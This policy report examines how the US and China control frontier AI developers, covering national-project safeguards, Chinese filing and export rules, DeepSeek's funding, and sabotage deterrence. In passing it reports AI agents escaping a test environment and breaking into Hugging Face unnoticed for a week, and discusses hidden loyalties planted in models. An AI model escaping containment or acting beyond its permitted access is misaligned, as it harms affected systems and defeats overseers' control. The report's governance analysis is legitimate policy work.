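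They also propose controls on how staff build the models. Separate teams would write the rules for a model's behavior, prepare its training data and train it, making it hard for one person to slip in a hidden loyalty. At least two people would review all code. After training, the project would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places, so anyone with access could later check whether the weights had changed. Staff could use a model without safeguards only if several people agreed and the system kept a record. The military would buy AI from more than one developer, which a single project would rule out unless it let some competitors survive.

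Hastings-Woodhouse concentrates on accidents and loss of control. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. This slows training somewhat and gives a saboteur a way to disrupt it, but it lets the people who first notice a problem act on it.

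The project would also have to stop at fixed points, such as before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to new systems. At each point, the staff would have to give the board a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if more than a simple majority of the board agreed. For the network-attacking model, the board could ask for proof that the test environment would contain the model before anyone ran it as an agent. The rule would therefore cover the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

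Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a board that took its job seriously would probably have to stop the project, perhaps for a long time. A president who had started the project to beat China would be under strong pressure to overrule the board. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes separating the people who track foreign progress from the people who build AGI, because the builders have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is.

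### Whether the safeguards would stop a president

Most of these rules would restrain the project's director more than they would restrain the president. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest model for a board with binding powers. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its five members, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. A president who could do the same to an AI board could get the vote he wanted by replacing enough of its members.

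The board's powers would also be too narrow for this danger. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board mainly to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. A model could pass every safety test and still help a president find legal pretexts to prosecute his opponents, and the board would have no clear authority to object. She leaves concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, although she says the project should plan for a coup by insiders. The plan might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but would be of little use if the plotter commanded the military.

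Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they still expect the safeguards to reduce the risk. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as limits a supplier has built into its models. Others would be hard to abolish without attracting attention, especially if they had few drawbacks and people understood why they existed. Some leaders might also never think of seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity.

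The last point is reasonable, because a safeguard that takes a year to dismantle gives Congress, the courts and voters time to react. But limits set by suppliers look weaker now that the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic for insisting on two of them, and a single project might leave no independent company to set such limits.

A better arrangement would give a veto to people the president can't dismiss. Suppose the project's computers would run a model without its safeguards only if three of five people entered separate keys. The project's director and an Energy Department official might hold two of the keys, while an officer of Congress, a judge and a representative of an allied government held the others. The president could order the first two to cooperate but would have to persuade one of the other three. The hardware would have to enforce this rule, because engineers could otherwise bypass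 it by copying the weights onto other machines.

While a national project still needs hundreds of researchers, they can refuse to work, resign or warn Congress, and the president can't continue the project without them. Once AI can do their jobs, they have much less influence. Davidson and colleagues therefore want people to keep control of each stage of development even after AI could do the work, although this would slow the project down and its leaders would be tempted to drop the rule in an emergency.

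Hadshar and Davidson suggest a smaller project that would only test for safety and do the first, most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models slightly behind its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have AI nearly as capable as the project's own, and could use it to look for hidden loyalties or to help Congress understand what the project was doing. A president would find it harder to cut off their access, because the companies would already have the weights. But a rival state could then steal the weights from any of these companies, as well as from the project.

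## State direction of AI companies in China

China's private AI labs remain in private hands, and officials guide them through permits, money, computing power and informal instructions. The Cairo Review calls this system *state steering*. Many American analysts regard the labs as nationalized in all but name and therefore think China already has something close to a national project, a view the Cairo Review finds incomplete.

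Chinese officials can forbid a company to do almost anything, but it is much less clear that they decide which models developers train or when they release them. The evidence varies a lot between policy instruments.

### Filing before launch

The best-documented tool is the filing system of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since August 15, 2023, a company offering the public in mainland China an AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) explains that a company needs a full filing if it built, fine-tuned or independently runs the model. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler local registration, which normally doesn't include a review of training data and methods, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC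 Registration* (Sabio, 2026).

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations for generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures count services, not models or companies. The regulator added 133 filings in September and October.

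The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a release license, because a covered service can't lawfully open to the public without it. It mainly covers what a model says. Providers must respect "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard requires applicants to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The network-attacking model could meet both targets and still be able to break into a hardened browser.

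The filing system generally doesn't cover research or internal use, so a Chinese developer whose agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, would not have broken any filing rule by running the test. Most of the American licensing bills don't cover research or internal use either.

### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three full party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before management makes them. In a private company, the party organization has a narrower formal role, which is to promote party policy, lead the trade union and check that the company obeys the law. This role gives officials a source of information and a way to pass on their wishes, but no legal veto over an AI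 model.

At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the party committee gained importance after regulators used their stronger powers against the company. In 2018 they ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app over vulgar content. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

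China's golden shares also mostly concern content. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of a subsidiary that holds licenses for ByteDance's Chinese apps, and filled one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A fund set up by the CAC partly owned the firm. A state-linked fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. ByteDance says its golden share has no effect on its business outside China. Such a director could object to an AI product, but there seems to be no public evidence of one deciding whether to train or release a frontier model.

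### Money and chips

China has committed large sums to AI and chips. Its National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has $8.8 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). The third phase of its main chip fund raised $47 billion, mostly for equipment and materials, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026).

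Private companies still pay for most frontier development. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about six times the AI fund's total. A developer that needs money can usually find it elsewhere, so the state has less influence as an investor than the size of its funds suggests.

The Chinese government has more influence over chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. President Trump later said that Beijing had also kept companies from buying the more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own" (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). If these accounts are right, both the US and Chinese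 governments are limiting Chinese developers' access to computing power, and Beijing is accepting slower training now to build a stronger domestic chip industry. State-owned companies are also building computing centers, which could let officials decide who gets scarce capacity.

### Intelligence laws and military buyers

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officers, after internal approval, collect data for an investigation or to protect national security. Both laws apply to companies whether or not the state owns shares in them.

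These laws clearly matter for the questions and documents that customers send to servers in China. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the US government banned federal agencies from using DeepSeek in October 2026, citing those servers and the possibility that Beijing could get sensitive data. It is less certain that a general duty to help intelligence agencies would let the agencies force a company to train a new model or remove its safeguards. Few Chinese executives would want to challenge such a demand in court. American law can also compel technology companies to hand over data, but a company can contest the order. Yahoo contested one in 2007 and lost, but the government later published much of the case.

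The evidence that Chinese AI labs do military work is thin. The Cairo Review finds no sign that they are deeply involved with the country's defense industry, and contrasts this with Anthropic, which placed engineers inside the NSA. But in June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies. These mentions don't show that DeepSeek took part, because any contractor or army unit can download its weights and build on them without asking the company.

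### Keeping researchers and companies in China

China made its travel controls on AI staff much tighter in 2026. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in May, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, but not usually by the staff of private companies. By September the limits also covered the spouses and children of certain executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

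The government also reversed a foreign takeover that had already closed. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and in March stopped two founders from leaving China (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order to undo the purchase. The order did not name Meta or give reasons (Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It*, 2026).

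China claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because engineers had developed its technology in China, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The same article reports that Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance now need approval before accepting American investment. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent of Meta again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

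### New rules for exporting models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a startup known for its open models, to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). On October 16 the government published a draft of such limits, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

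China's proposed export controls would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a license for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The licensed group includes the weights, source code and training methods of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or containing at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The rules could also cover models that rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Báo Quảng Ninh) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

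The draft is less restrictive than its scope suggests. In published answers to reporters, the ministry said developers releasing open models would get automatic licenses, in most cases as soon as they filed, and that weights already in the public domain would be exempt. It also said that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface is not an export, the opposite of the position the US Commerce Department took in its letter about Fable 5. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quoted by Shivam, says it is still unclear how the promised fast clearance would work.

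Suppose the developer of the network-attacking model were Chinese. Technology for finding security flaws with AI is on the draft's restricted list, so the company could sell foreigners access to the model but would need a license to give the weights to a foreign cloud company. If officials instead classed the model as technology for generating malicious code, which is on the prohibited list, exporting the weights would be illegal.

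The list was still a draft on November 17, two days after the public consultation closed. But since October 16, companies have had to register before selling or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. A company in Manus's position would have to tell the ministry about its sale in advance.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and paid for it with profits from his hedge fund. In early 2025, after its R1 model became famous, he turned investors away because he feared they would influence the company's decisions. He was especially wary of state-linked money because he thought it would make DeepSeek's models harder to sell abroad (Interfax's *Основатель стартапа DeepSeek отказался от прихода инвесторов в капитал компании*, relaying the Wall Street Journal).

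Liang changed his mind in 2026, mainly because competitors were hiring his researchers and he needed a market valuation to offer shares to the rest. In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report that private investors had to invest through a partnership run by Liang, got no votes and couldn't sell for five years. Under the reported terms, only the national AI fund invested directly, kept its votes and could sell when it liked. Reuters couldn't verify this.

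The fund invested roughly 1 billion yuan at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. That gave the state a stake of about a quarter of 1 percent. It can't outvote Liang, although it might have a veto under a separate agreement that outsiders don't know about. More state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Liang's stake fell from 81.65 percent in June to 67.4 percent, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Changing a Chinese company's charter or merging it generally takes two thirds of the votes, so if Liang's votes match his stake, he can still do either alone, by a narrow margin.

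The state also reportedly requires some DeepSeek staff to get permission to travel. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, but that it failed to train its next model on them and went back to Nvidia's for training. Despite DeepSeek's status as a national favorite, its regulator, the CAC, was reportedly investigating in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude.

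Content rules have affected Chinese models more visibly. In 2025 the American testing center CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center ran the weights on its own computers, so the bias came from the models themselves and would reach foreign users who download them.

DeepSeek still seems to make its own decisions about research, prices and release. Liang told investors that he put basic research ahead of short-term profit and would keep making open models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). In April 2026 the company published the weights of V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, under a license that lets almost anyone use and change them. V4 is below the parameter limit in the draft export rules, but the rules could still cover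 a similar model if it ranked high on a leaderboard.

Anyone can confirm that DeepSeek released its model weights by downloading them, but that doesn't prove its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was free to keep them closed. Chinese leaders also favor open models, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had a choice. Alibaba's behavior is better evidence of whether companies can choose, because it kept its best model closed while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published theirs. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, takes this as a sign of company strategy rather than government influence (Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). He adds that regulators already have the power to limit open releases and apparently haven't been worried enough to use it.

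### How the two countries compare

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Companies decide on training and most releases; officials clear public services and can block deals | Companies decide on training and releases; officials step in through export, purchasing and emergency laws |
| About what? | Mainly public use, chips, staff travel and exports | Mainly military use, foreign access and chip exports |
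| Who can see the work? | Regulators see filings; the public sees a list of services | Government testers see some models; the public sees safety frameworks and court records |
| What follows a refusal? | A suspended service, a travel ban or a canceled deal, with little hope in court | A fine, a lost contract or an export order, which a company can challenge |
| Who owns the result? | Mostly founders and private investors, with some small state stakes | Private shareholders |

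The American and Chinese systems became more alike in 2026. Each government made a company reverse a step it had already taken, on national security grounds that the government barely explained, and both are setting thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. American officials discussed taking 5 percent stakes in the leading developers, a far larger share than China's national fund bought in DeepSeek's first funding round.

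The clearest difference between China and the United States is the role of the courts. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final, so Meta and Manus probably had no way to appeal. American law also shields a president's decision to block a foreign takeover from court review, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company must first see the unclassified evidence and get a chance to answer it. Anthropic lost one of its cases against the Pentagon and won the other, and in both the courts gave written reasons that anyone can criticize.

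Investors and journalists also have less protection in China. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares, perhaps in 2027, and would then have to publish accounts, but regulators could stop the listing. In 2020 they halted Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. Ant is a finance company affiliated with Alibaba. Most of what outsiders know about travel limits and pressure over chips comes from unnamed people talking to foreign reporters. An American developer in a similar dispute can publish the government's demands, as Anthropic did.

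### How quickly China could change course

China could arguably start a security program within weeks. Officials already know which researchers matter most and can keep them in the country. They can direct state-owned computing centers, and they needed no new law to reverse the Manus deal. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving open models alone for now while making clear that it could stop them. According to the Cairo Review, a war scare over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or an American breakthrough could lead to harsher measures, but compulsory government access, control over computing and direct instructions would probably come before any seizure of a company.

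China may depend on private firms as much as the United States does. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their own research. A state takeover could drive away the engineers who make these companies worth controlling. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a key regulation requires officials to give equal weight to development and security, and he thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

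The first reading is right that officials could give the orders and companies would almost certainly obey, but the second is more convincing about what would happen a year later. Officials could tell Liang what to build, but he has already shown that he can't train a model on chips that aren't ready, whoever recommends them. The travel limits carry a similar risk. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that after Manus, founders will know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may start elsewhere, and talented students have a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission.

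## How rivalry between states changes the form of control

American officials cite China to justify many of their controls on AI, and Chinese officials cite the United States. Many people therefore expect competition to push both governments from ordinary regulation toward security clearances, secrecy, compulsory orders and perhaps a takeover of the developers.

Supporters of state control argue that advanced AI will decide which countries are militarily strong. They expect a rival to steal the best models or build better ones, and they think private companies can't prevent this. They conclude that the state must take charge of the work itself.

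Doubts about the separate steps add up. Someone who thought each step 70 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance of being right. (A takeover could still be more likely than that, because governments also act on bad arguments.)

### Testing the argument

Armed forces find AI useful, as the NSA's reported work with Mythos shows. But the argument holds only if AI is decisive. A country with the best hackers still couldn't count on disabling an opponent's missile submarines, and a failed attempt might start a nuclear war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as one of the hurdles a US national project would face. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI on its present course will probably lead to human extinction,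 so they are unlikely to underrate the technology.

Theft is a reasonable fear, given the Soviet spies at Los Alamos and the Google engineer convicted in January. Still, no company or government seems to have confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights. American officials also describe a comfortable lead over China. President Trump said on September 29, "We're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both men may be boasting or mistaken, but if they are right, the danger of being overtaken isn't close enough to justify emergency measures. Bessent also said that attackers were already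 using Chinese models against computer networks, a threat that doesn't depend on China being ahead.

The claim that companies can't protect their models is the best supported of the four, given RAND's doubts about keeping out the most capable states. But the government has a poor security record too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals.

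The final step is the weakest, because officials can improve companies' security without running the companies. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will treat its AI developers much like arms makers, with private owners, security-cleared staff, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

### Rivalry as a reason for less oversight

Fear of China has also persuaded the American government to ask less of its developers. In May, Trump called off the first signing of his executive order, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order*). He later cut the order's review of new models from 90 days to 30.

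National security officials had wanted the 90-day review and industry executives wanted about two weeks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relays reports from Semafor and Axios. The officials responsible for countering foreign rivals therefore lost to executives who cited competition with China. OpenAI had supported the original order, which suggests that the leading companies disagreed about whether a longer review would help China.

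It might not have, because a review before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model, and it gives the NSA an early look at the current one. The main cost is lost revenue that would have helped pay for later research. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, who helped persuade Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. Sacks also said the order was meant only for models with a real jump in cyber abilities, which would reduce the total delay even under a 90-day limit.

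Companies can weaken oversight without mentioning a rival. In 2024 India's technology ministry told AI platforms to get permission before launching untested services, then withdrew the advice within weeks after protests from the industry (The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight of AI*). Trump might have shortened the review even without competition with China, but that competition gave businesspeople a national reason for a shorter review, which also suited them commercially.

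The developers helped make this argument respectable. Buntz recalls that in 2024 Sam Altman called for a democratic vision of AI to prevail over an authoritarian one, and that in early 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that democracies "must have better models than those in China". When Amodei asked the industry in September 2026 to slow down, Trump refused. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump sees AI leadership mainly as a contest with China.

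Rivalry has therefore strengthened some controls and held back others. The United States has tightened its limits on renting chips abroad, banned DeepSeek from federal agencies and briefly blocked foreigners from using Fable 5. China has restricted researchers' travel and drafted export rules for models. These measures mostly keep technology away from the other side. But federal rules on what American developers should do before they train or release a model have stayed voluntary, and officials give competition with China as a reason.

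In the United States, rivalry has so far done more to weaken state control of AI development than to strengthen it. The main exception is the Fable 5 letter, which cut off American customers from an American company's best models for 18 days.

### Events that were supposed to cause a takeover

People who expect nationalization often name an event that would cause it. The Cairo Review lists four for the United States: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Other common candidates are an AI attack, the theft of a leading model, and a supplier's refusal to serve the military. Several of these have now happened in mild form.

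| Proposed trigger | Closest event by early December 2026 | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous new ability | Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public | Set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| An attack by AI | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Signed a voluntary accord and formed a task force |
| Officials learn too late | OpenAI itself missed the break-in for a week | Warned companies about late reports and published voluntary guidance |
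| A supplier's refusal | Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Threatened to compel the company, then excluded it |
| A major theft | None confirmed | Had no such case to answer |
| A rival's sudden lead | No Chinese lead that officials acknowledge | Tightened chip rules anyway |

None of these events led to a takeover. They may have been too small. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and a similar attack that shut down a power grid might have led to a very different response. Another possible explanation, which fits the forecasts less well, is that governments have many other ways to respond and try those first.

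Anthropic's open defiance of the defense secretary is the best test of whether refusal leads to a takeover. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and a government with another supplier has little need to seize the one that refused. A refusal probably leads toward a takeover only when nobody else can provide the model. Anthropic's Mythos came closer to having no substitute, which may be why the NSA reportedly deployed it despite the company's exclusion.

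The Cairo Review gives separate conditions for China, including a company becoming indispensable while resisting state guidance, and the loss of control over computing, for example if developers rely on foreign data centers or investors. It predicts that officials would try other controls before a seizure. China's draft export rules of October fit that prediction, although officials had already used similar methods against Manus.

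A sudden lead can also prompt rival states to consider talks, an effect that the lists of triggers leave out. According to the Cairo Review, American and Chinese leaders considered a dialogue on frontier AI at their Beijing summit in May, primarily because of Mythos, an American breakthrough.

Controls in one state can encourage controls in its rival. Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit the government's power. The Cairo Review calls this mutual suspicion the greatest danger, because each government may treat the other's partial measures as the start of a military program. It adds that controls can defeat their own purpose. A foreign customer who lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a new reason to choose a Chinese model whose weights nobody can withdraw.

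### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a different prediction about rivalry. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google. Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper was published and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

In one scenario, a state watches its rival race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate every other state. If it loses control, the resulting catastrophe may spread beyond its borders. Either outcome threatens the watching state, which therefore has a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

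A state that feared a rival's AI project could begin by spying on it, then have insiders or hackers covertly corrupt the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from an all-out bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They say the leading powers are already in this situation. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of each other's work.

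The argument counts heavily against a secret national project. A site with tens of thousands of chips and its own power station would show up in satellite images, and secrecy about its purpose would encourage a rival to assume the worst. Merging the developers would also concentrate a country's frontier work in fewer targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence on these grounds, arguing that the plan assumes rivals will accept permanent inferiority without interfering.

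Barnett and Scher also find that strict security is hard to combine with this kind of deterrence. A project's defenses would have to keep its models from terrorists while still allowing rival states to see its progress and sabotage it. A developer that reached RAND's highest security level would protect its weights but might remove the threat of sabotage that was holding everyone back.

A rough calculation shows how fragile the standoff could be. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival's project will lead to permanent domination, and considers that as bad as losing a major war. An act of sabotage with a 50 percent chance of working would cut the risk by 10 points. It would look worthwhile if it had a 5 percent chance of starting such a war, but not if it had a 15 percent chance. But suppose each success delays the project by only six months. An 18-month delay would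 then take at least three attacks. At a 5 percent risk each, their combined risk of war would be about 14 percent, more than the 10 points gained.

History gives some support to the worry that a successful attack can still leave the attacker facing a better-hidden project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret weapons program.

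Critics also point out that a state can't easily tell when to act. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a large training run could be either an attempt to build a better chatbot or a bid for dominance. One possible threshold for acting is the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. The Cairo Review expects no single moment of this kind and notes that nobody has clearly defined it. A state may therefore wait too long for certainty, or attack a commercial data center out of fear.

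A defender can answer that deterrence has always worked with some ambiguity, because leaders who aren't sure what will provoke an attack may keep well away from anything that could. The stronger reply is that states will spy on and interfere with a project they fear, whether or not anyone adopts this as a policy, so they would do better to agree on some limits. The public record of 2026 supports only the claim about spying. It contains reports of espionage but no known case in which one state sabotaged another's frontier training run.

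Barnett and Scher rate the standoff's risk of war as high, the same as for a US national project. They rate its risks of losing control of AI and of permanent authoritarian rule as medium, compared with high for the national project. For their preferred future, an internationally agreed halt, they rate every risk as low except permanent authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgments rather than calculations, and Barnett and Scher admit that thinking about sabotage is still at an early stage. But the ratings show why someone could dislike the standoff and still prefer it to a race between two national projects.

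### Inspecting a company and inspecting an army

An agreement would avoid some of these dangers if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Most proposals borrow from the international control of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept these inspections.

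Belfield proposes an AI counterpart to each, alongside his allied partnership. An international agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check that each country enforces rules on its own developers. A second agreement would give every advanced chip a unique number in a registry and have inspectors trace it from owner to owner. Later chips might contain hardware that helps with monitoring. Belfield argues that this could be easier than tracking nuclear equipment, because each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

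The system would build on domestic licensing. A company would first have to notify its government before a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. To catch undeclared runs, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that answered late might be busy with hidden work. The auditor would learn nothing about what any chip was computing.

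Random checks of this kind can detect secret use of even a small share of a company's chips. If a company secretly used 5 percent of its chips, an auditor who tested 100 at random would have a 99.4 percent chance of picking at least one of those used secretly. A private company would also find it hard to refuse the checks, because its government could take away its license or its chips, its customers and investors would ask questions, and its employees could talk to the inspectors.

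Suppose an army trains the network-attacking model. Inspectors can't test chips that aren't in the registry or enter a building the government keeps secret. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Licensing offices have no power over the commander, and an employee who reveals the project may go to prison. The commander also has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, because the same machines may hold war plans.

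The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not cover the programs that the two governments fear most.

States have sometimes accepted military inspections under other treaties. After 1987, American and Soviet officers visited each other's missile bases to confirm that both sides were destroying the weapons they had agreed to give up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of almost any site, though the host may conceal unrelated secrets. No member has ever used that power. Missiles are also easier to inspect than data centers because inspectors can count them and watch them being cut up. Counting the chips in a military data center would show its computing capacity but reveal very little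 about what it had been used to compute.

### Whether state control helps an agreement

A government that already directs its developers can promise more in a negotiation, which in this one respect makes an agreement easier. An American president who agreed with China to pause large training runs would have trouble keeping that promise today, because no existing law plainly lets the president stop one. Chinese officials could order their country's developers to pause through an informal request.

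Ownership or secrecy would add little to that ability, and secrecy would make the agreement harder to check. A government that runs its own project also has more to lose from stopping, because its generals come to depend on the models and its leaders have staked their reputations on winning. Private companies resist limits too, as the calls to Trump in May showed, but a legislature can overrule a company more easily than a president can admit that his own program should stop.

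A government that licenses private developers seems best placed to negotiate, because it has the legal power to keep its promises and most of the work stays where foreign inspectors could plausibly see it. The Cairo Review criticizes the June executive order on related grounds, arguing that it is unwise to keep model evaluations classified as models get closer to improving themselves.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports the idea of an AI version of the IAEA that includes China, but Trump does not. He has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

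### What the US–China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. They met on AI again in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News.

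At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word, except that the US statement uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

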